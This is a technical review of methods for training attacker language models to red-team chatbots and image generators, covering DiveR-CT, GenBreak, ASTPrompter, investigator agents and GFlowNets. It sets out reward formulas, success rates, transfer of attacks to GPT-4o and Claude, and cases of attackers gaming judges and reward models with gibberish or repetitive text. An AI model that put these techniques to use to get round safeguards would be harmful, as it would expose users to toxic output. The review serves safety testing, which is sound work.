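Training also pushes the attacker towards text that the classifier scores wrongly. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce non-linguistic text that gets high scores from reward models, which developers use to grade chatbots' answers. One reward model, which ranked first on a leading benchmark, gave the nonsense average scores of 33.64 and 43.78 in two versions of the experiment, compared with 17.48 for answers written by GPT-5. They didn't test gibberish classifiers, but the result suggests that a classifier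 that works well on ordinary text may still fail on text an attacker produces.

Hand-written rules are easier to inspect. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trains an attacker against AI agents, uses five rules that flag long runs of the same character, imitation of the system's own tags, words repeated five or more times in a row, a low share of distinct three-token sequences, and text that a standard compression program can shrink to less than a fifth of its size. If the text triggers any rule, a factor that is normally 1 drops to between 0.1 and 0.2.

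All of these rules except the one about tags detect repetition. Random letters repeat very little and compress poorly, so they would pass, even though one stated purpose of the rules is to stop high-entropy noise. The rules also allow a lot of repetition. About 70 per cent of the three-word sequences in the rambling Llama 2 prompt are distinct, well above the 20 per cent threshold. To catch both noise and loops, a developer would need to combine rules like these with a classifier or a likelihood measure.

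### Turning the penalty into a constraint

A fixed penalty keeps rewarding the attacker for making readable prompts slightly more readable. *DiveR-CT* instead sets a limit on gibberish and leaves the attacker free below it. It treats success in the same way, on the grounds that a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 is hardly more useful to a tester than one with 0.83. Only the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the novelty rewards remain in the quantity to be maximised, here called D. The full problem is

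max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ D − λ_safe · (C_safe − d_safe) − λ_gibb · (C_gibb − d_gibb) ]

C_gibb is the estimated probability that a prompt is not clean, and d_gibb is the limit, 0.1. (One published formula uses the negative of the probability that the prompt is clean, which could never exceed the limit, but the intended definition is clear from the table of settings.) C_safe and d_safe are the corresponding estimate and limit for the toxicity of the reply.

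The multiplier λ_gibb, which weights the gibberish penalty, starts at 1, rises while the average gibberish probability is above 0.1 and falls while it is below. At the published learning rate, and ignoring momentum, an average of 0.3 raises a multiplier of 1 by about 4 per cent in one update, while an average of 0.05 lowers it by about 1 per cent. The 0.1 limit applies to the average, so a batch can still contain some complete nonsense.

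The developers tested whether this helps by comparing it with a version that keeps the gibberish term as an ordinary penalty. They ran each version three times.

| Measure | Penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.681 ± 0.021 | 0.686 ± 0.005 |
| Variety of wording | 0.811 ± 0.014 | 0.834 ± 0.024 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.385 ± 0.024 | 0.391 ± 0.022 |

They describe the constraint as slightly better, but the differences are about the same size as the variation between runs, and none of these metrics measures fluency. A constraint is useful mainly because a developer can choose an acceptable level of gibberish more easily than guess the weight that will produce it.

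*DiveR-CT* also corrects a flaw in the reward for new meanings. Hong and colleagues' version averages a prompt's similarity over the whole history of prompts. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so if the attacker has already written t prompts, repeating the latest one changes its average by at most 2/(t + 1). After 100,000 prompts, that is at most 0.00002. An attacker that finds a bizarre prompt far from all the others can therefore keep repeating it for nearly the same novelty reward. DiveR-CT compares each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours, so after 16 copies the reward for that prompt is at its minimum.

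The prompts remained odd even with the gibberish penalty. When DiveR-CT's developers ran the older curiosity-driven method with that penalty, it produced prompts with words run together and, in one case, nine words joined by hyphens. DiveR-CT's own examples are more grammatical but hardly realistic. One asks about Christians eating "stupidly-shaped bread" while feeding chickens.

They scored how far the prompts' phrasing overlapped with a manually curated set of harmful queries, which comes closer to measuring realism than anything in Hong and colleagues' paper. The untrained attacker scored 0.170. At matched success rates of about 69 per cent, DiveR-CT scored 0.070 and the curiosity-driven method 0.040. Overlap in phrasing depends on subject matter as well as style, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that training made both attackers' prompts much less like the harmful queries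 people write, even with a gibberish limit or penalty in place.

### GenBreak: the same classifier with rules for punctuation

*GenBreak*, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, applies the same classifier to prompts for image generators. Its attacker is a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The reward is

toxicity + 0.6 · bypass + clean + word variety + meaning variety + 0.5 · image variety − P(gibberish) + symbols

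Here "bypass" rewards getting past the safety filters, and "clean" rewards avoiding a list of sensitive words. There is also a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005.

The developers added the last term because, after long training, the attacker began to misuse punctuation to make its prompts more varied, and the classifier didn't recognise the result as gibberish. The term is a rule-based score, which is 0 if a prompt follows all the rules and −1 if it breaks any. A prompt may contain only letters, digits, spaces and standard English punctuation, with no two punctuation marks in a row. It must include at least one word, and punctuation marks other than commas may not exceed 30 per cent of the number of words. The exception for commas suits image prompts, which are often lists of short phrases. The 30 per cent limit would also catch the chain of nine hyphenated words in DiveR-CT's comparison.

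The developers say the rules effectively prevent this misuse, but they don't discuss the gibberish penalty or the punctuation rules in their ablation study. Against Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, GenBreak's prompts were less varied in wording than the curiosity-driven method's in all three categories tested. For violent images, GenBreak scored 0.727 and the curiosity-driven method scored 0.848. Some of the older method's extra variety may have been punctuation, but GenBreak also penalises sensitive words and blocked prompts, and either penalty could have narrowed its vocabulary.

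## ASTPrompter: rewarding prompts that the target itself finds likely

ASTPrompter gives the attacker a higher reward for text to which the target model assigns a higher probability, rather than using a gibberish classifier. The idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers test aircraft and cars in simulation to find the most likely failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out the approach in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and tried it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. In a simulator, a reinforcement-learning agent controls what the system can't, such as the movements of other aircraft, and tries to cause a near collision.

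Searching only for collisions would be of little use, because a collision is almost always possible. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment, which no driving system could avoid. They therefore reward the agent at each step with the log-probability of the event it just caused. At the end, the agent gets a fixed bonus if the system failed, or a penalty based on how far the system was from failing.

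The sum of these log-probabilities reflects how likely the whole sequence was. Suppose one collision needs three mild deviations by another pilot, each with a probability of 0.1, and another needs a single violent turn with a probability of one in a million. The first sequence scores −6.9 and the second −13.8, so the agent favors the first even though it needs more deviations. If the bonus is large enough, the agent first finds a failure and then searches only for a more probable one.

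Researchers then applied the method to other vehicles and systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search it replaced. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the failures included a predicted turn that ran about three nautical miles past its intended end.

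### The reward for text

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models in *ASTPrompter*, and a revised version (2025) extends it to newer targets. They use text continuation rather than chat. The program takes a harmless passage from Reddit, the attacker adds text, and the target continues from there. A "reply" here means the target's continuation.

If s is the opening passage, x the attacker's text and y the reply, the reward is

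α · U(y) + ζ · U(x, y) + γ · log p_target(x | s) / len(x)

U is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how unsafe a text is. The first term scores the reply alone. The second scores the attacker's text and the reply together, to catch exchanges in which each part is harmless but the combination isn't. The third is the average log-probability per token that the target assigns to the attacker's text, which equals the negative log-perplexity. The weights α, ζ and γ are 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

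The second term also rewards the attacker for being offensive itself. With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, the judge flagged 85.9 per cent of the exchanges as toxic but only 33.3 per cent of the replies. When Hardy and colleagues removed this term, the share of toxic replies fell to 4.5 per cent. They think the attacker then came across too little toxicity to learn from.

The third term takes its probabilities from a different source than its aviation counterpart. Lee and colleagues use a model of the outside world, built by experts or learned from data. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a model of its users, but Hardy and colleagues use the target model itself. That is reasonable for testing whether a model continuing an ordinary text will produce toxic text without any help, which is one of their main concerns. But the target's probabilities are a much weaker guide to what people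 type, and a chat model's are weaker still, since developers often fine-tune such models only on the assistant's side of the conversation.

ASTPrompter also differs from the original method in dividing the log-probability by the text's length. Ten tokens with a log-probability of −3 each get the same likelihood reward as forty such tokens, although the longer text is about 10³⁹ times less probable. ASTPrompter therefore searches for text that is predictable token by token, while the original method searches for the most probable sequence of events.

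The likelihood term also differs from a KL penalty, which penalizes the attacker's own log-probability, log π(x), as well and so discourages the attacker from producing the same text every time. ASTPrompter's reward lacks that penalty, so the likelihood term on its own is highest for an attacker that always writes the single most predictable text.

### What an unlikely prompt has to buy

One extra unit of log-perplexity multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7 and lowers the reward by γ. Less likely text therefore increases the reward only if it raises the judge's scores by more than enough to offset that reduction.

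| γ | Rise needed if only the reply's score changes | Rise needed if both scores change equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

At the published weight of 0.1, the likelihood term would not be enough to stop the attacker from using a string of noise that worked every time. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an average log-perplexity of at least 10.8, compared with about 3 for GPT-2's own writing. Replacing ordinary text with noise would therefore lower the reward by about 0.8, while turning a harmless exchange into a completely unsafe one raises it by 1.5.

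### Training on pairs

The attacker learns from comparisons. It writes two continuations of the same opening, the target replies to each, and the program ranks the two by reward. This goes on for three turns, branching each time, so one opening gives seven comparisons. The training method is Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which minimises

( h − 1/(2β) )², where h = log( π(x₊)/ref(x₊) ) − log( π(x₋)/ref(x₋) )

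Here x₊ is the winner, x₋ the loser and ref the model that the attacker started from. The quantity h measures how far the attacker has shifted towards the winner since training began. It starts at zero, and training moves it towards 1/(2β). Training penalises overshooting as much as falling short, which limits how far the attacker drifts from its starting point. But the limit is loose with β at 0.01, because 1/(2β) is then 50, which means favouring the winner about 5 × 10²¹ times as strongly as before.

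A comparison records which text earned the higher reward, but not by how much. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the score for the whole exchange is halved. If text A has a log-perplexity of 3, a reply score of 0.2 and an exchange score of 0.4, its reward is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3, or 0.1. Text B, with a log-perplexity of 5 and scores of 0.4 and 0.5, earns 0.15. B wins narrowly, but the attacker learns from this win exactly as it would from a large one. At any γ above 0.125, A would have won and the attacker would have learned to prefer it.

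This gives likelihood more influence than its small weight suggests. If both replies are harmless, their scores are close to zero and the more predictable text wins. Untuned GPT-2 drew toxic replies from itself only 2.7 per cent of the time, so most comparisons early in training must be between harmless replies.

To keep the attacker from learning only to be predictable, Hardy and colleagues replace each pair, with a probability of one half, with one built from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 texts known to draw toxic continuations. The program cuts a text at a random point, has the attacker continue the first part, and marks the original second part as the preferred continuation without calculating a reward. Without these pairs, toxic replies fell from 33.3 to 23.6 per cent. The average log-perplexity hardly changed, but the highest value for any prompt rose from 9.9 to 25.9.

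### Results on Llama 3.1

The 2025 version's main target is Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024.

| Source of the text | Log-perplexity | Unsafe replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 3.07 | below 7.4 |
| Llama fine-tuned on known toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4 |
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39 |

Untuned text has a perplexity of about 22, compared with about 39 for ASTPrompter's. The attacker's text is somewhat less likely, but its success rate is about five times that of the best baseline.

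The abstract of the 2025 version presents the result more favourably, with a success rate 5.1 times higher and inputs 2.1 times more likely. But the fine-tuned model, which had the best success rate among the baselines, wrote slightly likelier text than ASTPrompter. The factor of 2.1 fits a different baseline, which had a log-perplexity of 4.42 compared with ASTPrompter's 3.67, since exp(4.42 − 3.67) is about 2.1. That factor is also per token, so over twenty tokens the same gap makes a text about three million times as probable.

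All the results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the outcome would vary if the training were repeated. In a previous version of the paper, the Llama attacker drew toxic replies from the same target only 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 14.0 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 9.0 per cent for human-written prompts. Its text was more predictable, with a log-perplexity of 2.80, and the judge was Detoxify, a classifier for explicit toxicity, so the results from the two versions aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the method's advantage depends heavily on the settings and the judge.

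The choice of judge can greatly affect how varied the attacker's text is. With Meta's Llama Guard as the judge, 1,000 continuations of one opening had a Self-BLEU of 0.957, compared with 0.748 for untuned text, so the attacker was writing nearly the same thing every time. When Hardy and colleagues reduced the influence of the judge's category for code interpreter misuse, Self-BLEU fell to 0.403. The attacker had presumably found a kind of text that reliably triggered that category. An attacker can exploit a judge's error with predictable text, just as it can with gibberish.

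### Changing the weight on likelihood

Hardy and colleagues trained attackers based on TinyLlama, a small open model, with values of γ from 0 to 1. As γ rose, the replies became less toxic. The researchers present this as a trade-off in which a developer can choose any point between very effective attacks and very likely ones.

In the GPT-2 experiments, raising γ from 0 to 0.1 made the attacker's text more likely, lowering its log-perplexity from 3.97 to 3.10. It also cut the share of toxic replies by more than half, from 74.9 to 33.3 per cent.

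That loss is much larger than the reward justifies. The attacker trained without the likelihood term had average scores of 0.736 for its replies and 0.932 for whole exchanges, so on the full reward, with γ at 0.1, it would earn 0.736 + 0.466 − 0.397, or about 0.81. The attacker trained on the full reward earned only about 0.45, so training on that reward produced an attacker that scored worse on it. The cause is uncertain with only one seed, but the ranking step is a plausible one, because it lets tiny differences in likelihood decide every comparison between two harmless replies. A developer who uses this method has to measure how much success is lost for a given gain in likelihood, because it can't be inferred from the reward's weights.

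Hardy and colleagues also tried removing both the likelihood term and the extra toxic pairs, which raised success to 83.2 per cent at a log-perplexity of 4.00. They treat this version as a stand-in for DeepMind's 2022 attacker, which they describe as ignoring likelihood. But DeepMind's attacker had a KL penalty and a reference model already fine-tuned on successful questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ASTPrompter would perform against it.

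### Attacking other models and training on the results

According to the abstract of the 2025 version, the attack transfers to Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B and TinyLlama. This table gives more detailed results from the earlier version. Each attacker in it trained against an unmodified copy of the model it started from.

| Attacker | Target | Log-perplexity under the target | Toxic replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
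| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 3.10 | 33.3 |
| GPT-2 | TinyLlama | 4.08 | 32.6 |
| GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.94 | 45.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 1.88 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | 1.24 | 26.0 |
| TinyLlama | TinyLlama | 2.09 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 8.0 |

Success depends more on the attacker than on the target. The small GPT-2 attacker from 2019 did over five times as well against Llama as the attacker that trained on Llama. These targets continue whatever text they are given, so an attacker that writes abusive text will probably get abusive text back from any of them.

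Likelihood does not carry over to a new target in the same way. Llama assigned a log-perplexity of 3.17 to its own untuned writing and 4.94 to the GPT-2 attacker's text (higher means less likely). A developer who trains an attacker against one model and uses it on another may get prompts that work but are improbable under the new target.

Hardy and colleagues also tried the Llama attacker on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model in 2024. It succeeded 24.5 per cent of the time, compared with 3.99 per cent for the baseline, which is some evidence that the attack works beyond plain text continuation. They couldn't have trained the attacker against GPT-4o, because the reward requires the target's probabilities for the prompt, which GPT-4o doesn't provide. Their research group, SISL at Stanford, also offers a toolbox, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Robust AI & Reinforcement Learning (ASTRA-RL)*, that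 lets testers swap the judge and the training algorithm.

One argument for likely prompts is that they make better safety training data. To test this, Hardy and colleagues had the attacker and an untuned model continue the same Reddit openings, then trained a target to prefer the untuned model's text. The retrained target was on average 45 per cent less toxic than before under attacks from GPT-2 and TinyLlama that started from two different sets of prompts. Because the comparison is with the target before retraining, it doesn't show that likely prompts make better training data than unlikely ones.

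Training on unlikely prompts can help too. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) retrained a model on 224 prompts, most of them probably close to noise. When they repeated the two attacks that had produced those prompts, the success rate fell from 33 to 2 per cent for one and from 42 to 11 per cent for the other.

### The realism loss in gradient-based red-teaming

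Wichers and colleagues included likelihood in a different kind of search. Their basic method optimizes a six-token prompt directly, without an attacker model. Each position starts with equal probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The program calculates how small changes to these probabilities would affect a safety classifier's score for the reply, then adjusts them to make the reply less safe. The target was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA.

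The "realism loss" adds a cost at each position:

− Σ q(token) · log p(token | earlier tokens)

where q is the prompt's current probability for a token and p is the probability that a pretrained language model gives it. Apart from the sign and the scaling, this is the average of the log-likelihood that ASTPrompter rewards.

The researchers compared ASTPrompter with their own reproduction of DeepMind's 2022 method and with human-written prompts from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Two of the researchers rated the coherence of fifty prompts from each automated method on a scale from 1 to 5.

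| Method | Log-perplexity | Coherence | Unique successful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 11.18 | 1.73 | 33 |
| Gradient search with realism loss | 7.94 | 2.29 | 86 |
| Language model fine-tuned by gradients | 6.94 | 2.89 | 20 |
| Reinforcement-learning attacker | 4.77 | 5.00 | 11 |
| Human-written | 4.56 | not rated | 3 |

The realism loss cut perplexity by a factor of about 25, but the resulting log-perplexity of 7.94 still means a perplexity of about 2,800, and the prompts usually contained repeated words or words run together. Producing fluent prompts with a likelihood term is much harder in this method than in ASTPrompter, because the gradient search starts from noise. ASTPrompter's attacker can already write English, so the term only has to keep it fluent.

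In one run, half of the prompts from the search with the realism loss were in German, and so were all of the prompts from the fine-tuned model. LaMDA had learned some German, so a likelihood term would do little to discourage it. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the safety classifier, trained mostly on English, sometimes wrongly flagged harmless German replies. For the realism-loss results in the table, they removed German tokens from the vocabulary.

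### Why likelier prompts can succeed more often

In both papers, some of the likelier prompts also succeed more often. The realism loss lowered perplexity and raised the success rate from 33 to 86 per cent. ASTPrompter's text scored 3.10 under GPT-2, where lower is likelier, compared with 4.45 for human-written prompts. It drew toxic replies 33.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for the human-written prompts. However, Hardy and colleagues found that an attacker optimised for success alone writes less likely text.

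These findings are compatible because the human-written prompts differ from ASTPrompter's in much more than likelihood. ASTPrompter trained against its target, while the human testers were writing for other chatbots. The gain from the realism loss may also be due to greater variety, as Wichers and colleagues suggest, since their measure counts each successful prompt only once. Changing only γ is a cleaner test, and there higher likelihood comes with lower success.

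Even if likely prompts work better on average, the best prompts may still be unlikely ones. Suppose 20 per cent of a thousand likely prompts succeed, but only 0.1 per cent of a billion unlikely ones. A tester who picks prompts at random would do better with the likely group. But a search for the most reliable prompt will probably end in the unlikely group, which contains a million successful prompts compared with 200 in the likely group. So discarding the least likely prompts from a finished batch could raise its success rate, while a stronger likelihood term during training lowers the rate.

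### Likely text and human text

Human-written prompts have higher perplexity than the models' own text under every target. This is evidence against Hardy and colleagues' argument that low-perplexity prompts are more likely to come up in ordinary use, at least for text that people write.

| Target | Untuned model's text | ASTPrompter's text | Human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.08 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
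| GPT-2 XL | 3.46 | 1.24 | 4.21 |
| TinyLlama | 2.57 | 2.09 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.17 | 2.80 | 4.90 |

These log-perplexities come from the earlier version of the paper. In the 2025 version, human-written prompts score either 4.28 or 4.42 under Llama. (The row for them and the row for AdvPrompter, a rival system, carry each other's citations, so it isn't clear which figure belongs to which.)

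Some of the gap comes from the set-up. The attacker and the untuned model sample at a low temperature, and only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70 per cent of the probability. Text sampled this way is bound to get a high probability from the model that produced it or a closely related one. People also use names, slang and abrupt changes of subject that no model predicts well. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains messages that people typed to a chatbot, although they were trying to provoke it, so it isn't a sample of ordinary messages.

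The likelihood term therefore pushes the attacker away from human writing once its text is more predictable than a person's. Hardy and colleagues count it as a success that their attacker's text is likelier than the untuned model's for three of the four targets in the table. For a developer who cares about users, this is a change for the worse. The GPT-2 attacker's most predictable text had a log-perplexity of 0.009, meaning GPT-2 gave each token a probability of about 99 per cent on average. This text was probably a repeating loop or something the model had memorised.

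*How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), a study of automated toxicity testing, more carefully treats perplexity as a sign of fluency only when it is both low and close to that of human text. A developer could apply this by penalising a prompt's distance from a typical human score in either direction. The study also warns that training on mixed languages, slang and program code can distort a large model's perplexity scores for English. It instead used a simple model, trained on novels, that predicts each word from the previous four, and asked people to compare the fluency of pairs of prompts. A model trained on novels has its own bias, and would give a hurried forum post a high perplexity score.

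A scoring model can also rate nonsense as likely. A search that tries to satisfy both a safety classifier and a small language model can end up with seemingly random words that the classifier misclassifies and the language model rates as fairly probable. The risk is greatest when the scoring model is small and the developer has set the likelihood threshold badly. ASTPrompter is exposed to this risk because the target does the scoring, so any string that the target wrongly rates as likely earns extra reward.

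The GPT-2 attacker's text had an average log-perplexity of 4.94 under Llama, a larger model that took no part in the training. That is almost the same as the 4.90 for human-written prompts and far below what random tokens would get, so on average GPT-2 had not been rewarding noise. Log-perplexity doesn't measure whether anyone would send those prompts, and the samples that Hardy and colleagues print include long strings of obscenities in answer to "Mondays, am I right?"

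## Investigator agents: sampling natural prompts in proportion to how well they work

A developer sometimes knows exactly which answer to worry about and wants to find out which prompts could lead to it. ASTPrompter isn't built for that, since it rewards the attacker for any unsafe reply. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker, which they call an investigator, to take one particular unwanted answer at a time and write prompts that would naturally lead to it. Some of the researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems and has since developed the idea further.

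The unwanted answer can be an exact string or a description. If it is a description, a second model checks whether the reply fits it.

### Elicitation, entropy and fluency

Let y be the unwanted answer, p the target's probabilities and π(x | y) the probability that the attacker writes prompt x when given y. Training maximises the average, over the attacker's prompts, of

log p(y | x) − β₁ log π(x | y) + β₂ log p(x)

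The first term is the elicitation reward, which increases with the probability of the answer given the prompt. The second is an entropy bonus, without which the attacker would do best by writing a single prompt for each answer. The third is the fluency term. Like ASTPrompter's likelihood term, it uses the target's probability for the prompt, but it sums the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so it penalizes longer prompts more.

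Now set both weights to 1. By the rules of probability, p(x) · p(y | x) equals p(y) · p(x | y), so the average becomes

log p(y) − KL( π(x | y) ‖ p(x | y) )

The attacker can't change the first part, and the second is highest when π(x | y) equals p(x | y). That distribution is the Bayesian posterior over prompts, which gives the probability that the prompt was x, given that y followed. It is also the ideal solution of the KL objective from the first section, with the target as reference model, log p(y | x) as reward and β = 1. In the ICML version of their paper, Li and colleagues describe the attacker as emulating this posterior.

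Suppose only two prompts can lead to y. The target gives prompt A a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and answers it with y half the time. Prompt B is a hundred times as likely, at 10⁻⁸, but leads to y only once in a thousand. Multiplying each prompt's probability by its success rate gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for A and 10⁻¹¹ for B, so the ideal attacker writes A about 83 per cent of the time and B about 17 per cent. An attacker trained only for success would always write A, and one trained only for likelihood would always write B.

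A's share means that if the target wrote text on its own for long enough, A would precede y in 83 per cent of the cases where y appeared. A developer could use the shares to find where a failure mostly comes from, provided that users write each prompt as often as the target would. If users sent A with a probability of only 10⁻¹², its share would be about 5 per cent. The weak point, as with ASTPrompter, is that the method uses the target as a stand-in for its users.

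With other weights, the ideal attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

p(x)^(β₂/β₁) · p(y | x)^(1/β₁)

and the shares no longer have that meaning.

### Learning to guess the question

It is easier to get an answer to a given prompt than to find a prompt for a given answer, so Li and colleagues first collected prompts, recorded the target's replies and trained the attacker to predict each prompt from its reply. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the attacker started as a copy of it. For the tests on harmful content, they took the first message of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT. After removing near-duplicates and messages shorter than 128 or longer than 1,024 characters, they had 110,163 prompt-reply pairs.

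This stage already approximates a posterior, because the attacker learns which prompts tend to precede which answers. Its prior is also more realistic than the one in the objective, since people wrote the prompts. But the data contain few harmful answers. When the desired answer was a harmful string, the attacker's best attempts made the target produce it only 2.6 per cent of the time.

The next stage is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which is closely related to the IPO method used for ASTPrompter. The attacker writes several prompts for the same answer, and the winner in each pair is the prompt that makes the answer more probable. The loss is −log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function and h, as before, measures how far the attacker has shifted towards the winner relative to a reference model. A larger h always lowers this loss, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed value of h.

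Li and colleagues' derivation assumes that the reference model assigns each prompt the same probability as the target model does, p(x). Their published algorithm instead uses the latest version of the attacker as the reference model, and they ran up to 15 rounds of DPO. Because the reference model keeps changing, the penalty only loosely enforces the fluency term in the objective.

### The collapse onto repetition

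Some of these attackers learned to write mostly prompts that ask the target to repeat the answer. For instance, to get "over the lazy dog", an attacker can write "The quick brown fox jumps", but it can also ask the target to repeat "over the lazy dog". The request is fluent and works, but it shows only that the target follows such requests.

The posterior itself offers some protection against this. A prompt that asks the model to repeat y contains y, so the fluency term includes all of y's improbability. Suppose y has a log-probability of −60 when nothing leads up to it, and the words asking for repetition add −10. The prompt then has a log-probability of −70, and it works almost every time, so its total stays near −70 when the log-probability of y given the prompt is added. A passage that leads up to y naturally might have a log-probability of −40, and y might have −20 given that passage,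 for a total of −60. The natural passage is therefore about 22,000 times as likely under the posterior.

DPO uses a single weight for both entropy and fluency, which was 0.1 in one of the main experiments. At that weight, the ideal attacker multiplies log p(y | x) by ten. The natural passage then scores −240 and the request for repetition still scores −70, so the attacker is e¹⁷⁰ times as likely to produce the request.

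### Separating the two weights

To keep the attacker varied, Li and colleagues gave entropy a larger weight than fluency. The objective then splits into the elicitation reward, an extra entropy bonus with weight β₁ − β₂, and a KL penalty with weight β₂. They optimise it with a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 that handles a difficult objective through a series of simpler ones. Here each simpler problem is a new run of DPO with the reward

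log p(y | x) − (β₁ − β₂) · log π̄(x | y)

where π̄ is the average of the attackers from earlier rounds. A prompt that those attackers would often write therefore earns less. The final attacker is a mixture of all the rounds.

In the experiment on ordinary web text, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. If the earlier attackers would write one prompt with probability 10⁻³ and another with probability 10⁻¹², the second gets a higher reward under the new formula even if it is up to 30,000 times less likely to produce the answer. In the first round, the attacker found repetition. In the second, it put a table of relevant facts before the answer, and in the third, it wrote openings that the answer would naturally continue.

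The larger entropy weight also weakens the protection against gibberish, because the exponent on p(x) falls from 1 to β₂/β₁, which is one sixth here. We can see this by adding a third prompt to the earlier example, a gibberish string C that always works.

| Prompt | p(x) | p(y \| x) | Share with both weights at 1 | Share at β₁ = 0.6, β₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 | 83% | 99.8% |
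| B | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 17% | 0.007% |
| C (gibberish) | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 | practically 0 | 0.15% |

The gibberish is now about 20 times as likely as the ordinary prompt B, and about 680 strings like it would together be as likely as A. Li and colleagues' attackers are more fluent than this suggests, presumably because they start from a pretrained model, which, as the researchers note, already steers them towards fluent text.

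### Success rates

The main tests used 574 harmful strings that the target should never produce and 50 requests that it should refuse, all from AdvBench, a 2023 benchmark. The attacker wrote 25 prompts for each string or request, and Li and colleagues tested the one that made the desired answer most probable.

| Attacker | Strings (%) | Entropy | Requests (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 2.6 | 0.35 | 42 | 0.33 |
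| After DPO (round 1) | 98.8 | 0.11 | 98 | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | 95.3 | 0.48 | 88 | 0.29 |
| Round 3 | 97.6 | 0.64 | 80 | 0.39 |
| Round 4 | 98.1 | 1.70 | 86 | 0.55 |
| All rounds combined | 97.7 | 3.42 | 98 | 2.08 |

The combined attacker is about as successful as DPO alone and far more varied. But counting only the best of 25 attempts is a generous way to measure success. If each prompt independently had a 15 per cent chance of working, and the ranking always picked a working prompt when there was one, the reported success rate would be 98 per cent.

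The choice of data for the first stage affected how well the prompts worked on other models. When the attacker was trained on WildChat, its prompts for the 50 requests succeeded 26 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to 28 per cent against GPT-4o, both 2024 models. Li and colleagues then replaced WildChat with UltraChat, a synthetic dataset, because real users' messages may include attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent against Llama 3.1 8B but fell to zero against Claude and to at most 8 per cent against GPT-4o. Some deliberate attacks therefore count as natural under a prior based on real users' messages.

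For hallucinations, Li and colleagues looked for prompts that would lead the target to endorse common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA test. The attacker first writes a reply that fits the description, then a prompt for that reply. The full method succeeded for 85.2 per cent of the misconceptions, against 81.7 per cent after the first training stage, so natural questions were already enough to expose most of these errors. In a separate comparison, a version that skipped the reply and wrote only the prompt did no better than the first stage alone.

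One successful prompt was a reasonable question about how matadors provoke bulls. Another was a first-person account of turning into a vampire, and the target played along and described the transformation. The judge counted this reply as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. A user who wrote that fluent message would probably be asking for fiction, so it is doubtful that the reply was a real failure.

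### When the prompts stopped being readable

Li and colleagues tracked the fluency term over nine Frank–Wolfe rounds on web text. It got worse in the second round, when the penalty on earlier prompts began, and then gradually recovered. A different way of averaging the rounds gave slightly better fluency and less variety. They did not vary the fluency weight by itself or ask people to rate the prompts, so the experiments don't show how much the fluency term contributes.

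Too many rounds of DPO could make success drop sharply, and the attacker then produced gibberish tokens. Li and colleagues suspect that the training pairs had become too alike. The loss may also have contributed. It depends only on the difference between winner and loser, so training can make both less probable as long as the loser falls faster. The lost probability has to go to other text, which may be nonsense. Li and colleagues kept the best of the 15 rounds, judged by how probable it made the answers, and sampled only likely tokens to avoid unwanted characters.

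The paper describes the successful prompts as natural language, unlike those of GCG, a gradient-based search that often produces gibberish. That is fair for most of the printed examples, but two third-round prompts are exceptions. One contains "excepwiseley" and "exaclly", and the other ends by repeating the same three words four times. The misspellings may partly come from the data, since WildChat users also make typos. The repetition looks more like the effect of a reward for novelty.

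### GFlowNet attackers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, also treat the search as sampling from a posterior, but for harmful replies in general. Their attacker should write each prompt with a probability proportional to

R(x) = exp( E[log t] / β ) · ref(x)^(1/γ)

where t is the judge's probability that a reply is toxic and the average is over the target's replies. Raising β makes the attacker less selective about toxicity, and raising γ makes it less selective about likelihood.

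The attacker is a GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, which trains by minimising

( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

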